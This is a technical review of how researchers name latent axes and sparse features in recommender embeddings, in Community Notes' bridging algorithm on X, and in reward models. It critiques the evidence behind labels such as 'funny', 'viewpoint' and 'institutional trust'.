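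A harder test used an existing data set in which 100 raters had compared popular films they had seen with a reference film, marking which were more or less violent, funny and so on. Göpfert and colleagues measured agreement with the raters as agreements minus disagreements, divided by their total, with clear differences counting double. Directions learned from the MovieLens tags scored only about 0.2 on 36 words, or about 60% of the weighted comparisons right. Allowing words separate senses raised this to as much as 0.39, or 69%, but part of the gain came from matching each rater to the sense that best fitted their own answers.

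Directions trained on raters' comparisons did much better. On raters left out of the training, they scored 0.52 (76%) with one direction per word and 0.67 (83%) with about four senses per word. The embeddings evidently held more information about these qualities than the tags had extracted. The results also mean that two directions called "funny" can order films quite differently, depending on whose use of the word they were trained on.

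A straight direction also cannot represent a preference for a moderate amount of something. If violence is a line in the space and ratings are dot products, the model can only represent each person as wanting as much violence as possible or as little as possible. Göpfert and colleagues therefore also tried directions in the inner layers of a deep network, because later layers can bend them. Accuracy for "dystopia" rose from 85.0% to 88.2%, but accuracy for "funny" fell from 77.5% to 75.4%.

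### Sparse features and their names

A sparse autoencoder doesn't require anyone to choose the words in advance, because its features are named after it learns them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to several kinds of recommender and called the method RecSAE. Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, wanted features that users or editors could turn up like knobs. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, studied fashion products.

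| | Wang and colleagues | Spišák and colleagues | Alfasi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Amazon groceries, MovieLens 1M, Last.fm music, Yelp businesses | MovieLens 25M (also songs, but without naming features) | Amazon Fashion, 182,207 products |
| Recommender | Four models, including matrix factorization and SASRec, a network that reads a person's history in order | ELSA, a linear model, and MultVAE, a variational autoencoder | Matrix factorization |
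| Embedding size | 64 | 1,024 | 20 |
| Sparse features | 1,024, with 8 active at a time | 8,192, with 16 active at a time | 50 |
| Source of names | Item titles and categories | Viewers' tags | Product titles and categories |

For each feature, Wang and colleagues took the ten cases that activated it most and gave five of them to a language model, Llama-3-8B, which wrote a description of the feature. The model then used the description to predict whether the feature was active in each of ten new cases, the other five and five in which it was inactive. A description passed if at least eight predictions were right.

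Between 9% and 23% of the descriptions passed, depending on the recommender and the data. Guessing by coin toss would pass about 5%, so some of the successes are probably luck. Three experts rated the matches' relevance 3.89 out of 4 on average. However, they saw only descriptions that had scored above 0.8, next to the items that activated the feature, so they could not tell whether a description was too broad.

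To match features to tags, Spišák and colleagues passed each film through the model on its own, recorded which features it activated, and combined this with how often viewers had given the film each tag. They then picked a feature for each tag using TF-IDF, a formula that favours matches that are frequent in one place and rare elsewhere. They measured how far each tag's pattern of features departed from the average tag's pattern, but did not check the resulting names on held-out films.

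The most distinctive tags were mostly people and franchises, such as Quentin Tarantino, James Bond and the Coen brothers. One feature was the best match for Anthony Hopkins, Ralph Fiennes, Edward Norton, "fbi" and "hannibal lecter", which all belong to films about the same fictional killer. Another was the best match for "space action", "space adventure" and "classic sci-fi". Spišák and colleagues suspect that this overlap comes partly from the first *Star Wars* film, which has all three tags and accounts for more than 0.6% of all tagging. A feature named after a genre may therefore largely reflect one very popular film.

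Alfasi and colleagues trained an ordered dictionary, in which the first five features must reconstruct the embedding as well as they can, then the first ten, and so on up to 50. Early features should become broad and later ones narrow. For each feature, they calculated the average cosine similarity between the products that activate it, weighted by how strongly they do so. The scores ranged from 0.075 to 0.201, out of a maximum of 1. Because the similarities come from the recommender's own embeddings, the score measures whether a feature picks out a tight cluster, not whether its label is right. One of the features that Claude Opus 4.5 labelled as women's clothing had one of the lowest scores.

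### Whether recommendations moved as the names implied

All three studies also changed the features and examined the resulting recommendations. Wang and colleagues took people for whom a given SASRec feature was already active, multiplied that feature alone by 10 or −10, and counted how often the concept it was named for appeared in the top ten recommendations.

| Data | Feature × −10 | Unchanged | Feature × 10 |
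|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 3.8% | 35.7% | 47.5% |
| Amazon groceries | 9.3% | 30.1% | 43.2% |
| Last.fm | 11.2% | 23.3% | 32.3% |

Unrelated concepts moved by at most half a percentage point. The names clearly describe what these features add to a recommendation list. But Wang and colleagues edited the person's embedding just before the model compares it with the items, so, as in matrix factorization, the edit is mainly a second test of fidelity.

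Spišák and colleagues blended a chosen feature into a person's profile. For a fan of classic Hollywood films and musicals, a 15% share of the "love story" feature added *Titanic*, *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music* to the recommendations, and the "David Lynch" feature added *Mulholland Drive*. For a broader test, the researchers hid some films from the model and picked, for each viewer, the tag that stood out most in the hidden films. With ELSA, a 10% share moved the recommendations towards films with that tag and kept them relevant to the viewer.

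The matching rule that worked better for ELSA failed completely with MultVAE because it assigned the same few features to many tags, and the other rule helped only partly. Yet by one of the measures Spišák and colleagues used, MultVAE had the most concentrated matches between tags and features. A clean-looking match between a feature and a word is therefore a poor guide to what the feature will do, and a rule that works with one recommender may fail with another.

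The weakest result comes from fashion. Alfasi and colleagues scaled six features together for 50 people, all with labels that referred to women's products. Women's products made up 53% of the top 50 recommendations before the change, 54% with the features at 1.5 times their usual strength, and 52% at half strength. Alfasi and colleagues describe this as evidence of a controllable gender axis. The shifts go in the right direction, and suppression removed bras and lingerie in particular, but each shift amounts to half a product in a list of 50, and they did not scale six other features for comparison. An effect this small makes the labels little use for controlling recommendations.

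### Item categories or reasons for liking

Most of the factor names from these studies are categories. Wang and colleagues list gluten-free baking mixes, baby food, *Star Trek*, romantic comedies, the Beatles and K-pop. Recovering these categories is a real finding, because the recommenders were given only records of who had chosen what, without titles. But the categories don't explain why people like the things in them.

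The naming methods made this outcome likely, because a language model given only titles and categories will describe features in those terms. Alfasi and colleagues also instructed their model to find the "MOST consistent taxonomy pattern" and gave "Women's shoes" as an example of a good answer. Their method could not have labelled a feature "comfortable" or "makes a good gift", even if that was why people bought the products.

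Some names suggest a reason for people's preferences that is probably wrong. A language model summed up the three restaurants that most activated one Yelp feature as French-inspired fine dining with a focus on wine. But all three are in Philadelphia, one is listed under beer gardens and nightlife, and word counts gave "Philadelphia" as one of the feature's top terms. People mostly review restaurants near where they live, so the feature may track location rather than a liking for French food.

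Many of the records do not measure liking. Alfasi and colleagues counted every rating as a positive choice, including one-star ratings. Any review counted as positive in the grocery data, as did a single play on Last.fm. Spišák and colleagues kept only ratings of 4 or more, which removes most of the evidence about what people disliked. This may help explain why "boring", one of the few tags that give a reason, was among those least tied to any one feature. Viewers may also disagree about which films are boring.

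To separate a category from a reason for liking it, a researcher needs cases where the two predict different preferences. Suppose an axis has comedies at one end, and the proposed reason is that people at that end want to laugh. Then among comedies alone, those people should favor the funnier films more strongly than everyone else does. A funny thriller should also appeal to them more than its genre would suggest. If the axis predicts nothing once genre is held fixed, "comedy" is the right name for it, since the test gives no support to the claim that these people want to laugh. None of the three sparse-autoencoder studies made this comparison.

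Göpfert and colleagues came closest, with raters who judged films on words such as "predictable", "pointless" and "believable". No catalogue uses these as categories, yet directions in the embedding space matched the raters' judgments fairly well overall. So ratings do contain information about qualities that cut across genres. But most funny films are comedies, so a "funny" direction could order many pairs correctly just by separating comedies from other films. Even a direction that ranked films perfectly by how believable they are would not show that anyone chose films for that quality. Researchers can't change how funny a released film is and see whose ratings fall, so comparisons within a genre are probably the best evidence that ratings can provide.

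## A deployed case, the viewpoint axis in Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, depends on a correct interpretation of its one latent axis, because its publication rule assumes that the axis measures viewpoint. A recommender works equally well whether or not anyone interprets its factors correctly.

Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. X shows a note to the public if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful. At first, a note needed only a large enough share of positive ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that contributors tended to favour notes from their own side, so one side could get a note shown without the other's support. On 28 February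 2022 X switched to a "bridging" algorithm that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree, and it infers who those people are from the ratings alone. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a similar rule, which requires agreement among people whose past ratings differed.

### How the note intercept decides publication

With ratings coded as 1, 0.5 and 0, the predicted rating of note n by rater u is

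r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

This is the earlier film model with a single factor. Here iᵤ and iₙ are the rater's and the note's intercepts, and fᵤ and fₙ are their positions on the viewpoint axis. A recommender uses the product fᵤfₙ to find what each person will like, whereas Community Notes uses it to account for the part of a rating that viewpoint predicts. It then judges the note mainly by the remaining note term, iₙ.

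In an invented example, every rater has a baseline μ + iᵤ of 0.4 and sits at +1 or −1 on the axis, and ten people rate each note.

| | Helpful ratings at +1 | Helpful ratings at −1 | Total | iₙ | fₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Note Q | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.4 | 0 |

Both notes have the same share of helpful ratings. For note P, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 on one side and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 on the other, so viewpoint explains nearly all its support. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the main conditions for publication: iₙ of at least 0.40 and fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5. Note Q barely meets both conditions, and note P meets neither. X refits the model every hour and publishes about 9% of notes.

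The kind of agreement note Q shows depends on how the raters at +1 differ from those at −1. If they are conservatives and progressives, the note has support from both political sides. If they were speakers of two languages, the same calculation would give high scores to notes that appeal to both language groups, and a note could pass even if only one party liked it.

The fit also depends on the penalties. The penalty on intercepts is 0.15, five times the penalty on factors, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026). When viewpoint and general appeal could both explain a rating, the fit therefore tends to attribute it to viewpoint. The original paper, *Birdwatch* (2022), says X's researchers wanted few false positives because publishing poor notes could damage the community and the company's reputation.

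Laprevotte shows that this penalty also makes the bar depend on the number of ratings. If r̄ is a note's average rating after subtracting the baseline and the viewpoint term, and k is the number of ratings, then

iₙ = r̄ · k / (k + 8.97)

A note with 10 ratings needs an r̄ of 0.76 to reach an intercept of 0.40, while a note with 100 ratings needs an r̄ of only 0.44. Laprevotte refitted the model and found 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only the intercept condition. About a third of them would have passed if they had kept receiving similar ratings. One more rating of "helpful" from somebody on the note's own side can even lower its intercept. The intercept iₙ is therefore an imperfect measure of helpfulness, even if the axis is labeled correctly.

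### Comparing the axis with political scales

The best outside check is *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2025). Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took all 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings up to March 2025, dropped notes and raters with very few ratings, and refitted the model. They then compared each note's position with the politics of the account whose post it corrected, because X does not reveal raters' accounts and outsiders therefore cannot look up raters' politics.

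To place those accounts, they recorded which members of parliament each one followed and extracted the main axes of variation in those choices. They then used an expert survey of political parties to convert these axes into a left-right scale and an anti-elite scale, which measures criticism of elites and institutions. The comparison covers the 13 countries with at least a thousand suitable accounts.

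In the United States, the match is close. 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative fₙ, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members had a positive one. A second check used citations of news outlets rather than data on who follows whom. Across 109 US outlets, the average position of the contributors who cited an outlet correlated at 0.74 with an independent rating of the outlet's political bias.

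For the international comparison, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used the AUC to measure how well an account's place on each scale predicts whether its notes are mostly positive or mostly negative. The AUC is the chance that the scale correctly orders two random accounts, one from each group. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect scale 1.

| Country | Left-right scale | Anti-elite scale | Main axis of following patterns |
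|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| Spain | 0.850 | 0.787 | 0.842 |
| France | 0.787 | 0.589 | 0.775 |
| Argentina | 0.682 | 0.860 | 0.863 |
| Israel | 0.624 | 0.719 | 0.729 |
| Brazil | 0.726 | 0.552 | 0.831 |

The main axis of following patterns averages 0.808 over the 13 countries, so the viewpoint axis follows national political divides. The best name for it varies by country: "left versus right" fits much better in France, and "anti-elite" fits much better in Argentina. In Brazil, the unnamed main axis does better than either scale, or even the two combined (0.767). The US has the clearest match, but its three figures are identical, probably because the survey had only two parties to place there, and two points define a single line. If so, the US data cannot show which of the two names is right.

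The named scales also need some interpretation. In Poland, accounts that described themselves as right-wing scored towards the left end of the left-right scale, because the survey's questions were mostly about economics and the country's main right-wing party supports some left-leaning economic policies. This reversal does not affect the AUC comparison, which measures alignment regardless of direction.

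The sign of the axis is arbitrary, but it was consistent across countries, and notes on right-leaning posts tended to have negative scores in every one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute this consistency to raters shared between countries. X fits one model to ratings from around the world, and 59.6% of people who had rated a note from Japan had also rated one from the United States, while only 7.3% of those who had rated a US note had rated a Japanese one. American disputes may therefore do much to shape the axis on which X judges Japanese notes.

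This evidence covers only part of the system. All the accounts followed at least three members of parliament, so they were unusually political. The data also exclude deleted posts, and users had deleted 33.4% of posts whose notes were published, compared with 15.1% of the others. Bertani and colleagues warn against treating the factor as a direct measure of ideology, since it may include other kinds of disagreement.

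The shape of the axis may also change over time. Bertani and colleagues fitted the model month by month around the switch to bridging and found that raters' positions became less sharply divided into two camps. The same change appeared among people who contributed both before and after the switch. Contributors may have adapted to a rule that rewards agreement, but the study had no comparison group, and the programme was growing at the same time.

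If the axis does capture the main political divide, the rule will hold back notes about that divide even when they are accurate. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, X published 6.9% of election-related notes and 14.7% of notes overall, by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's count. It published 39% of US notes about scams. The gap between election-related notes and notes overall was smaller but in the same direction in the British, French and German elections they examined.

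### Whether one axis is enough

X's researchers used a single factor to avoid overfitting the small pilot data set. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one factor is still enough for the far larger data set available now. They took 55.7 million ratings from July 2026, hid 2% of them, fitted the model with zero to three factors to the rest, and measured the typical error (root mean squared error) on the hidden ratings.

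| | No axes (intercepts only) | One axis | Two axes | Three axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on hidden ratings | 0.3771 | 0.3085 | 0.2899 | 0.2892 |
| Improvement from the last axis added | | 0.0687 | 0.0185 | 0.0008 |

The improvements are calculated from unrounded errors. The second axis adds about a quarter as much improvement as the first, and the third adds almost none. In five other random splits, the improvement from the second axis was always at least 0.015.

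Analysts often judge an axis by its share of the variance, which would have been misleading here. Andreou and Sirivianos randomly shuffled the rating values among the rater-note pairs, which removed any link between who rated a note and what they thought of it. A two-axis model fitted to this noise predicted hidden ratings no better than intercepts alone, yet its axes split the variance 50/50 because the noise was no stronger in one direction than in another. In the real data, a three-axis fit split the variance 36%, 33% and 31%, so the axes look equally important even though the third hardly improves prediction.

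### Why the second axis has no secure name

Andreou and Sirivianos named the axes by sorting notes into ten topics with keywords and looking at where each topic fell. They used the larger two-factor model described earlier, which was fitted to ratings from June 2026. Raters split most strongly along the first axis over immigration and elections, so Andreou and Sirivianos interpreted it as left versus right. On the second axis, notes about Ukraine (−0.195) and COVID (−0.194) were furthest from zero on average, while notes about immigration and cryptocurrency were near zero. They concluded that this axis separates people who trust mainstream institutions from people who don't, and called it institutional trust.

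The second axis might simply mark notes about COVID and Ukraine. To test this, the researchers removed both topics and learned each rater's two positions from the other eight topics. They then kept those positions fixed and, for each removed topic, used half of the ratings to place the notes and predicted the other half.

| Removed topic | Error with intercepts only | With the first axis | With both axes |
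|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

On both topics, the second axis improved predictions more than the first did. The improvement disappeared when Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the second positions among raters, so it did not come from the extra number that each note received. People's ratings of notes on guns, climate or scams therefore helped predict their ratings of notes on vaccines. Some notes may cause more arguments than others, but that cannot explain the result either, because the model has to predict which raters will like a note.

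This is strong evidence for a second lasting difference between raters, but the test does not show what that difference is, or even that the transferred axis is the one the researchers had named. After rotation to principal axes, the first axis of the new fit correlated at 0.63 with the original first axis. The new second axis correlated at −0.26 with the original first axis and 0.26 with the original second, so it resembled neither closely. The original axes had barely moved when the researchers resampled the notes, but resampling keeps the mix of topics roughly the same. Here they changed the mix by removing the two topics on which they had based the name. The two axes of the new fit also had similar spreads, with singular values of 541 and 489, so the angle between them and the original axes is poorly determined.

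Other differences between raters could carry over from topic to topic just as well. Some people are more lenient than others, and people at both political extremes may differ from moderates in a way that a left-right axis misses. In the original fit, these two differences together account for 9.6% of the variation in active raters' positions on the second axis, and the regional and language groups that X assigns account for 7.1%. These shares are small, but notes in Greek script have an average distance from zero of 0.46 on the second axis, compared with 0.31 for notes worldwide, so region or language may explain part of this axis.

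Andreou and Sirivianos have no measure of anyone's trust in institutions, and they present the name as their own interpretation. It has some indirect support, because X's single factor partly follows the anti-elite scale in several countries, as one would expect if the factor blended two axes. Neither team ran the more direct test of comparing the second axis itself with such a scale or with survey answers from raters.

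### Notes that divide raters along the second axis

Publication rates differ greatly along the second axis, whatever it measures. Andreou and Sirivianos took the 20% of notes that divided raters least along the first axis, kept those with at least 100 ratings, and grouped them by distance from zero on the second. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the group nearest zero and 11.7% in the group furthest from it. Without the 100-rating minimum, the rates are 45.8% and 2.7%, but part of that difference arises because notes far from zero on the second axis get fewer ratings.

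Adding a second axis to X's model would not get these notes published under the current rule. Suppose everyone at one end of the second axis rates a note R helpful and everyone at the other end rates it not helpful, with equal numbers and the same political mix at each end. With the baseline of 0.4 from before, a one-axis model treats the disagreement as noise and predicts the average rating of 0.5 for everybody, so iₙ is 0.1. A two-axis model explains the disagreement with a second factor of 0.5, but iₙ is still 0.1.

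The real intercepts show the same pattern. These are the averages for notes that hardly divide raters along the first axis, grouped by distance from zero on the second axis. They are on a different scale from X's threshold of 0.40, so only the trend matters.

| | Nearest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Furthest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-axis fit | 0.793 | 0.759 | 0.701 | 0.647 | 0.581 |
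| Two-axis fit | 0.801 | 0.766 | 0.693 | 0.627 | 0.563 |

These notes have smaller factors than average in the one-axis fit (0.24, compared with 0.41), so the limit on fₙ is probably not what stops them. In that fit, they look like notes with little political slant that people did not find very helpful. The second axis shows that raters at one end did find them helpful.

X would need a new rule to use that information. Requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than the present rule, while accepting agreement across either one would be more permissive. Some of these notes may also be rightly hidden, because a low intercept can mean that a note is poor.

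### Where the neutral point lies

Even if one axis were enough and "political viewpoint" were exactly the right name for it, the note intercept would depend on which point of the axis counts as neutral, and ratings cannot determine that point.

Gamba and colleagues prove this with a simplified model. Leave out μ and the raters' intercepts, and write q for a note's quality, v for its leaning and u for a reviewer's ideology. The rating is

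r = q + uv

A reviewer at u = 0 rates notes purely by quality, so "quality" here means how a neutral reviewer would rate the note. Now choose any number γ, subtract it from every reviewer's ideology, and adjust the qualities to match:

u′ = u − γ and q′ = q + γv

The new rating is q′ + u′v = q + γv + uv − γv = q + uv, the same as before. Both descriptions fit every possible rating equally well, but they differ on who is neutral and how good each note is.

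In the paper's example, note A leans left (v = −1) and has a quality of 0.8, while note B leans right (v = 1) and has a quality of 0.6. The three reviewers have ideologies of −0.5, 0 and 2. With γ = 1, the neutral point moves one unit to the right.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Original quality | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Quality after the shift | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 |
| Rating by the reviewer at −0.5 (now −1.5) | 1.3 | 0.1 |
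| Rating by the reviewer at 0 (now −1) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Rating by the reviewer at 2 (now 1) | −1.2 | 2.6 |

All six ratings stay the same, but note B is now the better one. Any γ above 0.1 reverses the order, because the quality gap of 0.2 shrinks by 2 per unit of γ. For any two notes with different leanings, some shift reverses their ranking. No method that uses only ratings can avoid this, however much data it has.

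This freedom is separate from rotation. A model with one factor has no second axis to rotate into, but its zero point can still shift because the note intercepts can change to offset the shift.

### How the penalties choose a neutral point

A fitted model does return one answer, and the penalties determine which. Among descriptions with the same ratings, the fit prefers the one with the smallest penalty. Leaving aside the stretch of the axis, the part that depends on γ is

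λᵤ Σ(uᵢ − γ)² + λ_q Σ(qⱼ + γvⱼ)²

The first sum is smallest when γ equals the average reviewer's ideology. If quality is unrelated to leaning and the leanings average zero, the second sum is smallest at γ = 0, the true neutral point. The fit settles between the two. With n reviewers, m notes, an average reviewer at ū and an average squared leaning of σᵥ², Gamba and colleagues derive

γ* = ū / (1 + (λ_q/λᵤ)(m/n)σᵥ²/τ²)

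where τ is the amount by which the fit stretches the reviewers' side of the axis. In the example ū is 0.5, and equal penalties give γ* ≈ 0.26. The estimated qualities become 0.54 for note A and 0.86 for note B, so an ordinary fit puts the worse note first.

The model is guaranteed to put every set of notes in the right order only if the average reviewer is neutral (ū = 0). Even then, ratings must follow the simple formula, and quality must be unrelated to leaning. In simulations with 101 reviewers and 100 notes, the total quality of the model's top ten notes was 0.7% below that of the ten best when the average reviewer was neutral, and 21% below when the average was two standard deviations from neutral. When ratings depended instead on the squared distance between reviewer and note, the shortfall was 14% even with a neutral average.

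Raising the penalty on quality moves the neutral point away from the average reviewer. With the average reviewer at 2, the fitted γ fell from 1.69 when the quality penalty was a tenth of the reviewer penalty to 0.04 when it was ten times the reviewer penalty. X's researchers chose a fivefold penalty on intercepts to keep poor notes out, but it probably also influences whose viewpoint counts as neutral. If better notes tend to lean one way, though, a heavier penalty pulls the neutral point towards a wrong value.

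At the other extreme, when γ equals ū, the model ranks notes by their average rating across all reviewers. This arguably gives the reviewers what they want, but they are volunteers, and their average may differ from that of X's users or the public.

It is hard to tell from the published notes whether the fit's neutral point is skewed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no significant difference between the shares of positive and negative notes that X published. A fit with a skewed neutral point could also produce this apparent balance, because the fit itself sets the boundary between positive and negative.

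Fixing the neutral point requires information from outside the ratings. Gamba and colleagues suggest using notes that experts have already judged, which would anchor the model to the experts' viewpoint, or facts that bear on a note's quality, such as whether it cites sources. Another option is to require high ratings from both sides. Only notes with high quality and little leaning can meet that requirement, and a misplaced neutral point barely changes their scores because the error is γv. X's limit on fₙ helps for the same reason. However, the zero point of the notes' leanings can also shift, with the raters' intercepts absorbing the change, so the penalties also affect which notes fall within the limit.

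Laprevotte proposes a rule that drops the note intercept. It counts support, opposition and raters separately on each side of the axis, and publishes a note if its record is at least as strong on every count as those of several notes that X has already published. Further checks guard against weak or contested notes. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule published 75.4% of the notes that X had published and 35,945 others. A separate sample of raters graded these additional notes about as highly as the notes that only X's rule had published. But the proposed rule still assigns raters to sides by the sign of fᵤ, so a different neutral point would move some of them to the other side and could change which notes qualify.

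## Components and sparse features inside reward models

A reward model turns an embedding with thousands of dimensions into one score. Researchers have decomposed the embedding into principal components or sparse features to find out what goes into that score.

### Principal components as reward heads

Luo and colleagues took 550,000 pairs of responses, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. They computed the embedding difference δ (chosen minus rejected) for each pair and ran principal component analysis on the differences. Each component v serves as a separate reward head with the score v·φ(x,y). They call the result a Decomposed Reward Model.

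They tested the 100 leading heads on two public benchmarks. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and RPR sorts its pairs of responses by the quality that makes one better, such as humour. The table gives the share of RPR pairs that each listed head ranks correctly, for two reward models. Component 0 has the largest variance.

| Quality | Gemma-2B, ordinary trained head | Gemma-2B, best component | Llama3-8B, ordinary trained head | Llama3-8B, best component |
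|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 (9 and 26) | 0.719 | 0.899 (10) |
| Storytelling | 0.662 | 0.825 (12) | 0.838 | 0.912 (5) |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.817 | 0.885 (12) | 0.875 | 0.981 (37) |
| Scientific rigour | 0.881 | 0.881 (34) | 0.940 | 0.964 (0) |
| Humour | 0.690 | 0.964 (9) | 0.893 | 0.952 (7 and 37) |
| All five | 0.714 | 0.735 (0) | 0.853 | 0.839 (0) |

Component 9 of Gemma-2B is the best component for both humour and user-friendliness, and a chatty tone could explain both scores. Component 12 leads on both storytelling and creativity. Component 0 is the best on safety in both models, but it is also the best overall (tied with component 8 in Gemma-2B), so these results don't reveal a separate safety axis. Luo and colleagues inferred what the components mean from benchmark scores like these. They acknowledge that they did not go through the heads to identify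 what each one measures, because there are thousands.

Choosing the best of 100 heads on the same pairs used to test it also inflates its score. The RPR categories have as few as about 80 pairs each. If 100 heads guessed independently on 80 pairs, the luckiest would typically get about 64% right, so luck can't explain 96% on humour, or even 80% on user-friendliness. But a score of 80% on so few pairs has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so luck may well determine which of several good heads scores highest. Choosing the head on half the pairs and scoring it on the other half would be fairer.

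### What the labels contribute

Luo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why principal components should match preferences. They shift the differences so that their mean is zero, then look for the reward head w that maximises the average of log σ(w·δ) minus a penalty λ‖w‖². At the maximum, the gradient is zero:

E[(1 − σ(w·δ)) δ] − 2λw = 0

For small scores, they replace 1 − σ(t) with ½ + ct, where c is a constant. The ½ drops out because the mean is zero, which leaves

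cΣw = 2λw

with Σ as the covariance matrix. This is the equation that defines principal components, so w appears to be one of them.

The argument fails once c, which the paper leaves unspecified, is replaced by its value, −¼. The equation then becomes Σw = −8λw, and because a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, the only solution is w = 0. This makes sense because the data no longer favour either end of any axis once the mean is removed.

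Forcing w to have length one, as they do earlier in the derivation, does not rescue the argument. For small t,

log σ(t) ≈ −log 2 + t/2 − t²/8

Averaging over centred data removes the middle term and turns the last one into −wᵀΣw/8. The best direction is then the one with the least variance, which principal component analysis would list last. The correct sign therefore reverses the link that Luo and colleagues call approximate.

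Centring causes the trouble, because labels affect the covariance only through the mean δ̄, which the analysis subtracts. If one keeps the mean, the same approximation gives

w = 2(S + 8λI)⁻¹ δ̄

where S is the average of δδᵀ and I is the identity matrix. An ordinary reward head thus starts from the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, and shrinks it most along the lines where the pairs vary most.

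For example, suppose that one response in every pair is 3 units longer than the other, and that length is unrelated to accuracy and to annotators' choices. The chosen response is 1 unit more accurate in 75% of pairs and 1 unit less accurate in the rest. The difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses then has a variance of 9, and the difference in accuracy has a variance of 0.75. The first component is therefore length, which predicts 50% of choices, and the second is accuracy, which predicts 75%.

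Component 0 probably did best overall in both models because the embeddings came from models that developers had already trained as reward models. Such training separates good and bad responses along the direction of the original reward head, so much of the variance should lie there. The RewardBench scores for Gemma-2B fit this explanation, with 0.735 for component 0 and 0.733 for the ordinary trained head. The cosine between component 0 and the original reward head would be a direct check, but Luo and colleagues do not report it.

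The components become more useful once a few labels weight them. To adapt to a new user or category, Luo and colleagues take five labelled pairs (15 for RewardBench), compute each head's average loss Lᵢ on them, and give the head the weight

kᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ)

The 100 heads in this experiment are 50 components and the same 50 with their signs reversed. Because log σ(t) − log σ(−t) = t, a component v gets exp(v·δ̄) times the weight of its reverse, where δ̄ is now the mean over the labelled pairs. The weights therefore depend on the labels again, through the mean that centring had removed.

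The next table compares the weighted components with random directions weighted in the same way. Where random directions were drawn in two ways, the table gives the better of the two results. Gemma-2-9B is a language model that had not been trained as a reward model.

| Embeddings and benchmark | Ordinary trained head | Random directions | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, RPR | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.900 |
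| Gemma-2B, RewardBench | 0.733 | 0.787 | 0.814 |
| Llama3-8B, RPR | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| Llama3-8B, RewardBench | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.885 |
| Gemma-2-9B, RPR | 0.746 | 0.630 | 0.796 |
| Gemma-2-9B, RewardBench | 0.759 | 0.770 | 0.830 |

With Gemma-2B, random directions and five labels account for 13 of the 19 points gained on RPR. On humour alone, random directions reach 0.907, so information about humour must be spread widely through the embedding. The components beat random directions in every row, by the widest margin with Gemma-2-9B on RPR. The components seem to be a good basis for learning a preference from little data, perhaps because they keep the main ways in which responses differ and drop much of the noise. They can do this without any single component matching a human concern. The weights for storytelling and humour correlate at about 0.87, so both preferences use largely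 the same components.

### Three ways to use sparse features

Unlike principal components, sparse features do not have to be perpendicular, so they are more likely to match separate concepts. Three systems from 2025 use sparse features in reward models in different ways.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the score itself out of features. Their system, SARM, cuts off the upper half of a Llama 3 model and passes the embedding at the cut through the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. If zᵢ is the activity of feature i, the reward is

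r = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

Inactive features add nothing, so each score breaks down exactly into the contributions of at most a couple of hundred active ones.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, leave the reward model as it is and use features only to inspect it. They measure how differently each feature behaves on chosen and rejected responses in safety data. If hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are its total activity on the two sets, its score is

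sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

where the constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. A positive score means that the feature is more active in the responses annotators preferred.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) designed *SparseRM* to be a reward model that needs few resources to train. They pick the 128 features that are active more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite pattern. They then project the embedding onto these features' directions and feed the 256 results to a small network.

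| | SARM | SAFER | SparseRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | New, trained on web text | New, trained on web text and then on safety data | Public ones for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 |
| Number of features | 16 times the embedding size | 16,384, with 64 active at a time | 256 selected directions |
| How the score arises | Weighted sum of active features | Ordinary reward head | Small network on 256 projections |
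| Preference pairs for training | 80,000 | About 102,000 | About 1,000 per task |
| Source of names | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions |

Reward models built on sparse features can be accurate. The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 72.2 for a reward model with 70 billion parameters. SparseRM, with under 1% as many trainable parameters, matched or beat most of the conventional reward models that Liu and colleagues trained on the same small data sets.

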